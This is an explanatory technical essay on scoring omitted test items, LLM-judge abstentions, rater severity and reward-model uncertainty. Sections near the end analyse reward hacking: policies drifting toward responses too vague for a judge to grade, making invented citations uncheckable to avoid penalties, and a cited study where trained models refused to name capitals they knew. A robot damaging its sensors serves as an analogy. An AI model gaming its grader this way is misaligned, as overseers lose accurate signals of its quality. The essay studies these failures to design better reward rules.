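### Omitted and unreached questions in tests

Test designers distinguish questions that a student skips from questions at the end that the student never reaches. Suppose a student takes a test of ten questions with four options each, gets six right and two wrong, and omits two. The score depends on how the test treats the omissions:

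| Treatment | Score | Assumption about the two omitted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | The student would have got both wrong |
| Ignored | 75% | The student would have done as well as on the other eight |
| Fractionally correct | 65% | The student would have guessed at random |

Frederic Lord proposed the third treatment in 1974. It counts an omitted question with four options as a quarter correct, because a random guess earns that much on average. Counting omissions as wrong gives a student who guesses an advantage over an equally knowledgeable student who leaves the question blank. Ignoring omissions lets students who know the rule raise their scores by answering only the questions they are sure of.

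*On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* presents a case for giving no credit for unreached questions. Students were supposed to answer every question, and they showed no performance on the ones they didn't reach. Most students also expect no credit for a blank unless the instructions specify otherwise.

A fourth approach models the omissions. Holman and Glas developed a version in 2005, and Glas, Pimentel and Lamers, in *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, extend it to answers with several levels. One equation describes whether answers are correct, and another describes whether the student answers at all:

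$$P(\text{answers question } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi-\gamma_i)}}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the student's tendency to answer, and $\gamma_i$ is high for questions that many students leave blank. Fitting both equations together gives an estimate of the correlation between $\xi$ and ability. If that correlation is 0.5 and a student's tendency to answer is one standard deviation below average, the estimate of their ability starts half a standard deviation below average. Their answers then move it up or down.

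The model needs a weaker assumption than missing at random. Among students with the same ability and the same tendency to answer, whether a student skips a question must be unrelated to whether they would have answered it correctly. This can fail if students skip the questions they don't know. In *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018) therefore assume that a student omits a question only after failing to find the answer and deciding not to guess.

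In simulations, modelling omissions helps when the model matches how they arise. *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration* found that ignoring such omissions significantly increased estimation errors, and that adding an equation for the missing answers largely solved the problem. This correction worked almost as well as one based on the actual variables that caused the omissions.

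In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker simulated omissions that depended on the missing answer, on a general tendency to omit, or on both. None of the methods they compared was unbiased in all three cases, and counting omissions as wrong was unbiased only under very specific conditions. They also cite work by Rose, von Davier and Xu in which the treatment of omissions can change the ranking of countries.

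Until 2012, PISA counted every missing answer as wrong. Since 2015, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, it has treated unreached questions as though the student never received them, but still counts omitted ones as wrong. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* explains that PISA also uses the share of questions a student didn't reach to help predict the student's ability, so it can still take slowness into account.

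Experts disagree about whether omitted questions should count as wrong. Some say they never should. Others say it depends on what the test is meant to reward, which is a decision that no statistical analysis can settle. For example, a question that a student didn't reach should count as wrong if the test is meant to measure whether students can finish under time pressure, but not if it is meant to measure only mathematical skill.

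### When the grader leaves the blank

Test-takers leave their own blanks, but in rubric grading the judge leaves them, which undermines several of the arguments above. A student had a chance to answer, can choose whether to guess, and knows or can find out the scoring rule. The model that wrote a response does not control whether the judge abstains, so counting an abstention as a failure is fair only if the response caused it.

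The distinction between omitted and unreached questions applies better to automated judges. If the judge runs out of time or budget before the last criteria, the missing scores reflect nothing about the response, so it makes sense to treat those criteria as not administered. But if the response stops halfway because its author hit a length limit, the evaluator has to decide, as in PISA, whether finishing within the limit is part of the task.

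Lord's fractional credit gives a student who omits an item the score they could expect from guessing at random, since a right guess earns the point. The same rule would give half a point for an abstention on a met-or-unmet criterion, because a random guess between two verdicts is right half the time. But a judge's guess doesn't change whether the criterion was met, so the chance of guessing right doesn't justify half credit.

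The model with two traits needs the largest change, because the tendency to abstain belongs largely to the judge, whereas the tendency to omit belongs to the student being tested. Some responses are harder to judge than others, so an evaluator could still give each response a second trait for how easy it is to judge. It is uncertain whether this trait would correlate positively or negatively with quality. Students often skip questions they can't answer, so many omissions suggest low ability. But a judge may abstain either because a response is confused or because it makes a correct argument that the judge can't follow.

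With a single judge, the verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right for a particular abstention. Several judges help, because some may decide a criterion on which others abstain. The evaluator could then describe the chance that judge $j$ gives a verdict on criterion $i$ of response $n$ by

$$\log\frac{P(\text{verdict})}{P(\text{abstention})} = \xi_n - \gamma_i - a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the judge's reluctance to decide. This separates a cautious judge from a response that every judge finds difficult. It isn't suitable for abstentions with a plain external cause, such as a lost attachment, since no underlying trait explains them.

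### Adjusting for strict and lenient judges

When some judges abstain, different responses also end up with verdicts from different judges. A response graded mostly by lenient judges then has an advantage. Many-facet Rasch models, which exam boards use for essays and other work with human graders, add a severity $s_j$ for each judge:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{met})}{P(\text{unmet})} = \theta_n - b_i - s_j.$$

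Suppose a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5 grades one response on ten criteria of difficulty 0 and passes it on seven. A strict judge with a severity of 0.5 grades a second response on the same criteria and passes it on five. The first response has the higher raw score but the lower estimated quality, 0.35 compared with 0.5. A judge of average severity would be expected to pass the first on 59 percent of the criteria and the second on 62 percent.

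The evaluator can estimate each judge's severity only if the judges' work overlaps. If one judge grades only system A and another only system B, the evaluator can't tell a strict judge from a weak system. Cascades have a similar problem, because the stronger judge sees mainly the hard cases. The weaker judge's rejected verdicts provide some overlap if the evaluator keeps them, but they all come from cases where that judge was unsure. Having both judges grade a random sample of cases gives a better comparison.

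Researchers have begun to apply these models to LLM judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one for ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. In the notation above, with $\theta_n$ for the quality of the summary and $b_i$ for the difficulty of getting a high rating on dimension $i$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } c+1)}{P(\text{rating } c)} = \theta_n - b_i - s_j - \tau_c.$$

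The only new term, the threshold $\tau_c$, allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others. Raising a rater's severity by 1 multiplies the odds of the higher rating by about 0.37. The study also checks how far the actual ratings are from the model's predictions and whether the raters use all five points of the scale.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a many-facet model to raters' answers to ten survey questions about the hatefulness of comments. It follows the stricter Rasch tradition, in which the data have to fit the model, whereas many other users of item response theory would add parameters until the model fits the data. For a rubric, the Rasch approach would mean rewriting or removing a criterion that doesn't fit. This is reasonable if the criterion is vague but risky if it covers something important that the other criteria miss.

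Evaluators who give a judge a single severity value also assume that it is equally strict about everything. It may not be, since in Peng and colleagues' results from coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was often too strict about conditions that were optional or had never arisen. A model with one severity per judge would spread that strictness over all the criteria and raise the estimated quality of responses on which the judge had made no such mistake. An evaluator can add a separate severity for each type of criterion, but this requires more verdicts. Evaluators also need to estimate severity again for each new version of a judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* examines both severity and instability between versions in its audit of essay scoring.

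Severity is relative to the other raters in the same analysis. If every LLM judge in a panel is too lenient, the analysis can still classify some as strict and others as lenient, but it can't detect the leniency they share. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits separate models to human and LLM raters, so a severity of 0.5 in one group isn't directly comparable with 0.5 in the other. Fitting one model to both groups, with some responses graded by both, would reveal a difference in severity between them. Human graders also vary in strictness, and in 2026 Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish proposed using item response theory to correct human labels for this before evaluators use them as a reference.

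## Reward models with missing attributes and uncertain preferences

A reward model is a language model trained to output a numerical score for a response's quality. It is much faster than a judge that writes out its reasoning, which matters in reinforcement learning because every step produces many new responses to score. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), models that learn this score from pairs of responses are still the default, although the developers of DeepSeek-V4 dropped theirs and had the policy itself grade responses using rubrics.

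### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each and a label for the one that people preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns the two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ into the probability that people prefer the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

This is the Rasch model's curve, with the second response's reward in place of the question's difficulty. Training minimizes $-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$, which raises the reward of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

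A reward model of this kind can't abstain. It scores every response, and one response ranks higher than another unless their scores are equal. A small difference in scores can mean that the responses are equally good or that the model can't distinguish between them. Even a large difference can be wrong when a response is unlike the training data. Developers can allow for abstention in the training labels, the loss function or the way they use the rewards.

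### Ties and "cannot say" in the labels

Annotators often find two responses equally good. Many developers discard such pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta did this when it trained Llama 3. Discarding ties can remove most of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after doing so. Other developers make annotators choose one of the two responses.

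Two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Write $\Delta$ for $r_1-r_2$. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold, which leads to

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The formula for $y_2$ has $\Delta$ in place of $-\Delta$, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio of wins to losses to stay as it is in the Bradley–Terry model:

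$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}\, P(y_1 \text{ wins}).$$

Higher values of $\theta$ and $\nu$ make ties more common. Chen, Yang and colleagues use $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, at which two equally good responses tie half the time.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that forcing a choice shrinks the differences a reward model learns. They assume that ties follow the Rao–Kupper formula and that annotators pick at random when they see no difference, which on average counts a tie as half a win. Even with unlimited data, the learned difference is then

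$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The table applies this and the corresponding calculations to two responses whose true rewards differ by 1.

| Treatment of ties | Learned difference if ties follow Rao–Kupper | Learned difference if ties follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Model them with the right formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discard them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
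| Force a choice | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Discarding ties loses data but does no other harm under Davidson's formula, because ties don't change the expected ratio of wins to losses. Under Rao and Kupper's formula, it exaggerates the difference between the two responses, because the weaker one rarely seems better by more than the threshold and most of its wins become ties.

The experiments give only moderate support for modelling ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model. Translations and summaries got worse when the researchers added nearly tied pairs to the training data as ordinary wins and losses, but not when they labelled the same pairs as ties and used a version of DPO with either tie formula. Liu and colleagues found that a model with ties did better than plain Bradley–Terry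 on data in which language models had labelled the ties. Neither study used ties that people had declared.

A "cannot say" answer needs different treatment from a tie. A tie is evidence that two rewards are close, and training on it pulls them together. An annotator who can't follow either of two proofs provides no such evidence. If one proof is valid and the other isn't, recording the answer as a tie would teach the reward model that they are equally good. It is better to drop the pair or find an annotator who can judge it. If developers drop many such pairs, the reward model learns little about difficult proofs but still scores them.

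### Attributes labelled in only some of the data

Some reward models score several attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, and then combine the scores into one number. Few datasets label every attribute. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) names HelpSteer2, with only 20,000 samples, as one of the few with good human ratings on several attributes. Larger datasets mainly use ratings by GPT models.

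ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built on Llama-3 8B, combined eight datasets with 19 attributes between them. A response from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, has five ratings and lacks the other 14. The training ignores missing ratings, which amounts to a masked loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{19} m_{ik}\,(\hat r_{ik} - r_{ik})^2.$$

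Here $r_{ik}$ is the rating of response $i$ on attribute $k$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, $\hat r_{ik}$ is the prediction, and the mask $m_{ik}$ is 1 if the rating exists and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a response has a safety rating of 1 and no helpfulness rating, and the model predicts 0.8 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness. The loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Filling in 0 for the missing helpfulness rating would add $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and train the model to predict low helpfulness for responses from the safety dataset.

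The mask applies only during training. Afterwards, ArmoRM predicts all 19 attributes for every response, so a poem gets a score for code readability. A second component, the gate, uses the prompt to assign each attribute a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It can give code readability almost no weight for a poem, much like the skip rule. But the gate learns its weights from preferences between responses, so a low weight may only mean that an attribute didn't help predict those preferences.

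ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArmoRM averaged 62.3 on five newer benchmarks, while its starting model averaged 64.3. The paper's own model, trained on ArmoRM's data from the same starting point, averaged 66.2. It also uses a masked loss, but divides each response's loss by the number of labelled attributes, so a response with one rating counts as much as a response with five.

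Another option is to have language models supply every label. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash rate 20,000 responses from 1 to 5 on all five attributes and trained on the average of the two ratings. No ratings are missing, but only because both models had to return a number even when an attribute, such as narrative fidelity, had little to do with the prompt. Averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 2 and 4 give the same training target as two 3s.

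### Estimating how uncertain a reward is

To abstain at the time of use, a reward model needs an estimate of its uncertainty. This estimate most often comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting values or training samples. The developer takes the mean of their rewards as the reward $r$ and the standard deviation as the uncertainty $u$. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of several methods, turns these into an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$, where $\beta$ sets the width. If two responses' intervals overlap, the order of the responses is uncertain.

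The spread of rewards across an ensemble of Bradley–Terry models can overstate uncertainty. The models' predicted preferences depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves them unchanged. If one member gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1 and another gives them 7 and 6, the members agree completely about the pair, even though their rewards for each response differ by 5. *RewardUQ* limits this problem with a training term that pulls each pair's rewards toward a sum of 0. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids it with a model that takes both responses as input and outputs only the difference.

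Their uncertainty comes from the distance between a new pair and the training data. With $\phi$ for the model's internal description of the pair, it is

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$, computed from the training pairs, is small in directions that those pairs cover well. As a result, $u$ is close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows for unfamiliar ones at a rate set by $\lambda$. A single model computes $u$ in one pass.

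A variance head is an extra output that predicts how much rewards for a response vary. It mainly captures disagreement among people, and it usually assumes a bell curve, though real ratings can split into two groups. Wang, He and colleagues examined repeated human ratings of helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 and found that 43 percent of responses had ratings at least two points apart. Their model therefore draws many sample rewards for each response, which can form separate clusters.

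*RewardUQ* found that no method was consistently best. Performance depended most on model size and the choice of starting model. Methods that add only a small component to a fixed language model did much better when that model had already been trained on preferences. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning.

### Lowering the reward

Many methods use the uncertainty to lower the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules are versions of one formula. For an ensemble with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, it is

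$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\right),$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means more pessimism. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ falls to 0, it approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble. If the rewards follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$.

Suppose the policy writes one familiar response, which all five members of an ensemble score at 0.6, and one unfamiliar response, which they score at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. With $\beta = 0.1$:

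| Rule | Reward of the unfamiliar response | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Full formula | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Lowest member | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 0.30 | −0.30 |

All three pessimistic rules push the policy away from the unfamiliar response. If that response's true quality is 0.8, they train the policy to avoid the better answer. The variance penalty also puts the reward below every member's score, which Hahami and colleagues identify as a flaw of that shortcut when $\beta$ is small. Abstaining would leave the pair out of the update, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

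The argument for pessimism is that training searches for high rewards, so it tends to favor responses that the reward model overrates. A high but uncertain reward is therefore more suspect than a typical one. A policy that exploits such errors raises its reward without writing better responses, which researchers call reward hacking. If the unfamiliar response is a hack, the penalty discourages it, while abstention only fails to encourage it. But a policy that avoids everything unfamiliar can't discover better answers, so some methods add a bonus for uncertainty during exploration.

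According to Hahami and colleagues, earlier work by Coste and others found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking. When Wang, He and colleagues used their model to pick the best of several responses, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean raised accuracy only slightly, by less than 0.4 points. Rejecting the 30 percent most uncertain decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 1 to 7 points. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because someone still has to deal with the rejected cases. On pairs about helpfulness, accuracy rose from 80.8 to 88.1 percent. This implies that the model was right on about 64 percent of the pairs it rejected, so those verdicts still contained some information.

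Members of an ensemble, like judges on a panel, can share a mistake. If all five overrate long answers by the same amount, their standard deviation is 0, so neither a penalty nor abstention helps. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several real reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with $n$ unbiased members, the expected quality of the trained policy approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows. If the members share a bias, training converges on the policy that the biased reward favors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined grades of several models got better at school mathematics at first, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, as had happened with a single grader.

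### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

Xu and colleagues escalate uncertain pairs to a judge, as in the cascades described earlier, instead of lowering their rewards. They trained a pairwise model based on Llama-3.1-8B on 6,766 human preferences. If $u$ is below a threshold, they use the model's estimate of the difference between the responses. Otherwise, the judge, a 2025 reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1, decides which response is better or calls a tie. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

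| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but selecting them still gave higher accuracy than selecting pairs at random for the same time. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24 percent of pairs took as long as sending it a random 42.5 percent, and accuracy was 90.6 percent compared with 89.1 percent.

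The method also works in training, because the advantage of one of $K$ responses can be rewritten as its average difference from the others:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i - r_j).$$

The judge can supply any of these differences. A tie counts as a difference of 0, so that pair does not push the policy in either direction. A win counts as a preference probability close to 1. If that probability were 0.99, the difference would be 4.6, so one judged pair would affect the advantage as much as a comparison to which the reward model assigned a probability of 0.99.

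Xu and colleagues trained a policy on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. When uncertainty routing sent 18 percent of pairs to the judge, the policy won 29.8 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It won 28.5 percent with random routing and 28.1 percent with the reward model alone. Results on MT-Bench were mixed. With the fewest judge calls, random routing scored 7.71 out of 10 and uncertainty routing 7.65. The gains in policy training were much smaller than those on the reward benchmarks.

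Several systems from 2026 use one model for both a quick verdict and a slower, reasoned one. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reads a verdict from the first token and lets the model reason at length only when its confidence is low, which reduced token use by 22.5 percent. *CAMEL* (2026) uses a similar confidence gate, while *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) starts longer reasoning when parallel attempts fail to converge. These systems save computation, but because the same model gives both verdicts, extra reasoning can't supply knowledge or evidence that the model lacks. They also always give a verdict, so a developer who wants abstention still has to decide what happens to the reward when the model remains unsure after longer reasoning.

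## How abstentions distort a reinforcement learning reward

A scoring rule can misstate the quality of responses in an evaluation, but in training it can also change the responses, because the policy writes new ones after every update and can drift toward those on which the judge abstains. In the earlier benchmark of 1,000 responses, half of which truly passed, skipping the abstentions gave a pass rate of 60 percent because the judge abstained more often on failures. If training made every failing response too vague to judge, skipping the abstentions would give a pass rate of 100 percent, although still only half of the responses would truly pass.

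If vague responses score higher than clear failures, training makes them more common, even if the policy doesn't plan it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias instead of the quality. If the policy can influence how often the judge abstains, the rule for scoring abstentions becomes part of that bias.

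### When an abstention pays

Suppose a positive criterion carries a share $a$ of the rubric's total weight, and a response scores $s$ on the other criteria. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge would pass the response on this criterion if it gave a verdict. The expected reward with a verdict is then

$$(1-a)\,s + a\,p.$$

Comparing this with the reward after an abstention shows when the policy gains from one:

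| Rule | Reward after an abstention | An abstention pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | $s$ | $p < s$ |
| Partial credit $\lambda$ | $(1-a)\,s + a\lambda$ | $p < \lambda$ |
| Zero or worst case | $(1-a)\,s$ | never |

Response X from the earlier example scores 6/7, or 0.86, on the criteria other than B, which carries 30 percent of the weight. If X had a 60 percent chance of passing B, its expected reward would be 0.78 if the judge gave a verdict on B, and 0.86 if the judge abstained under the skip rule.

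The skip rule also gives the policy more opportunities to gain from hiding criteria as it improves. A policy that scores 0.5 on the rest of the rubric gains only from hiding criteria that it passes less than half the time, while one that scores 0.95 gains from hiding any criterion that it passes less than 95 percent of the time.

On penalty criteria, the zero rule is no safer than the skip rule. Let $b$ be the size of the penalty as a share of the total positive weight, and $t$ the probability that the judge would find the fault. Ignoring clipping, a verdict lowers the reward by $bt$ on average, while an abstention doesn't lower it under either rule. Hiding a fault therefore raises the expected reward whenever the judge has any chance of finding it. If an invented citation carries a penalty of 0.2 and the judge would catch it 90 percent of the time, making it uncheckable raises the expected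 reward by 0.18. Only the worst-case rule removes this incentive completely, because it applies the penalty even when the judge abstains.

The probability $p$ describes the judge's verdict, which may be wrong, so a lenient judge changes the comparison. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still awarded credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. A policy trained with such a judge has little to gain from abstentions, because empty statements usually earn full credit. If the judge abstained on these statements instead, they would earn less even under the skip rule, as long as the rest of the response scored below 0.82.

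It is hard to predict how strongly a policy will respond to such incentives. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model's initial accuracy was 70 percent, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at a penalty of 2.34. At 1.25 times this break-even penalty, the model still answered 94 percent of problems after 100 training steps. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99 percent, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. In this experiment the policy itself abstained, but partial credit for a judge's abstentions would offer the policy a similar safe payoff.

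### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, R1 to R4, and the judge grades them on three criteria of equal weight. The third criterion requires that the citations support the response's claims. R3's citations don't support its claims, but they are too vague for the judge to check, so it abstains.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
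| R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 | 1 | 1 | abstention (truth: 0) |
| R4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The next table gives each response's advantage relative to the mean of the whole group. A common mask removes the third criterion for all four responses.

| Treatment of the abstention | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| Zero | +0.25 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
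| Common mask | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| Fill in the group mean | +0.19 | −0.14 | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Drop R3 | +0.22 | −0.11 | none | −0.11 |

Under the skip rule, R3 scores 2/2 and gets the same advantage as R1, so training rewards vague citations as much as sound ones. R2's citations fail just as R3's do, but they can be checked, so R2 gets a negative advantage. The zero rule gives the correct advantages here because R3 does fail the criterion.

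The common mask, which Yin and colleagues use in *RAR^2*, treats R2 and R3 alike, so a vague response no longer scores higher than a clear failure within the group. But it also discards the verdict that R2 failed, so training now reinforces R2. R4 is penalized more than before because its one failure now counts for half of its score instead of a third.

Filling in the group mean gives R3 two thirds of a point, because two of the three responses with a verdict pass. R3 scores lower than it does with skipping, but its advantage is still positive.

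If R3's citations are instead sound and the judge couldn't open the sources, R3 deserves full marks and the skip row gives the correct advantages. The zero rule gives R3 an advantage of −0.08, which pushes the policy away from a perfect response. The group mean pushes every response in the right direction but gives R3 only half the advantage it deserves. The common mask still reinforces R2, which is wrong whether or not R3's citations are sound.

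Fan and Yoon found that removing one wrong award could reverse the sign of a response's advantage in recorded training groups. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes their size but not their signs.

### Dropping the whole response or prompt

Dropping R3 can make unscored responses more common over many updates, even though it moves the policy neither toward R3 nor away from it.

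The best evidence comes from responses that hit a length limit before reaching a final answer, which also leaves the grader without a verdict. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off roughly 40 percent of responses. If an unfinished response earns 0, the expected reward on a prompt is

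$$E[r] = P(\text{finished})\cdot E[r \mid \text{finished}].$$

The policy can raise overall accuracy by finishing more responses or by making finished responses more accurate. Dropping unfinished responses from training removes the first of these from the objective. In Skywork's experiments, this raised accuracy on finished responses, but the share of unfinished ones grew steadily and overall accuracy fell. The Skywork report calls this "a form of reward hacking". Results were in between when unfinished responses counted toward the group's mean but produced no update of their own. The final method gave unfinished responses a reward of 0, although some would have been correct with more space. Models trained in these ways were equally accurate once the limit was 32,000 tokens.

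Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, saw a similar pattern on coding tasks. Responses grew toward the length limit faster when they excluded more of the truncated ones from updates, and performance declined rapidly when they excluded all of them. But excluding only a random share of the truncated responses that were neither wrong nor repetitive gave better final results than excluding none. They wanted the model to write longer responses, so the growth in length was partly intended.

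In a simple model, dropping unscored responses makes them more common on prompts where the policy usually fails. Suppose 10 percent of the policy's responses to a prompt succeed, 60 percent fail and 30 percent are unscored. The model has one adjustable parameter for each kind of response, and an update raises the parameter for successes and lowers the one for failures by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, failures lose more probability than successes gain, and the unscored share rises to 31.5 percent. If instead 60 percent succeed and 10 percent fail, the same update lowers the unscored share to 28.5 percent.

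Dropping responses can also make the worse of two strategies look better, just as skipping verdicts reversed the order of two systems in the earlier benchmark example. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) warns that when a learner repeatedly chooses among options, ignoring missing outcomes or assuming that they are missing at random can produce a loss that grows in proportion to the number of choices. A learner that ignored missing outcomes when choosing between those two systems, which truly pass 50 and 55 percent of the time, would keep choosing the worse one and lose an average of 0.05 passes per choice.

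A developer can instead drop every prompt on which the judge abstained at least once. This keeps the comparison fair among responses to each remaining prompt, but discards much of the data. With 14 criteria and eight responses, a prompt needs 112 verdicts. If the judge has an independent 1 percent chance of abstaining on each verdict, only 32 percent of prompts remain, and at 5 percent almost none do. The remaining prompts tend to have short rubrics and cover subjects that are easy for the judge. The policy then gets little training on harder subjects, although users will still ask about them.

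### Rewards that the learner never sees

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reinforcement learning model of this situation, in which every action earns a reward but a separate monitor determines whether the learner sees it. One example is a household robot whose owner is sometimes away. Spilling water is just as bad when nobody is home, so the robot shouldn't treat missing feedback as a sign that every action is equally good. It also shouldn't learn to avoid criticism by damaging the sensors. An LLM judge that abstains is a monitor of this kind, and vague citations have much the same effect as a damaged sensor.

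Some rewards may stay hidden however much the learner explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) defines the best policy as the one that does best under the worst reward function the learner can't rule out, in which every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure that the learner can never observe. A learner following this policy takes the gold, even if the third path holds the treasure.

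This gives the worst-case rule a theoretical basis, with two qualifications. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm first tries to observe every reward it can, and assumes the worst only about the rest. For a rubric, this means escalating abstentions before counting them as failures. The theory also assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or nothing. But LLM judges also give wrong verdicts, and the worst-case rule doesn't protect against those.

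Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested simpler treatments of missing rewards with a simulated robot that gets +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. Ignoring unseen rewards or replacing them with 0 could lead to poor policies. On this scale, 0 gives unseen mistakes and unseen successes the same neutral score. Using a model to predict the missing rewards worked better and came close to the best possible policy in some environments. But the model could also generalize to situations where its predictions were wrong, so Mohammedalamen and Bowling added a cautious version that trains on the most pessimistic of several reward models.

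Cautious judges can also do harm, which *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured in language models. The study trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and saying "I don't know" earned half a point. The strictest judges accepted an answer only at very high confidence and counted all other answers as wrong, which amounts to the zero rule for uncertain verdicts. One judge gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was 98 percent, so the answer earned nothing.

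That judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had known 187 other such capitals, none of which appeared in the training data. After training, it refused to name 98 percent of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it could still name 94 percent of the refused capitals correctly.

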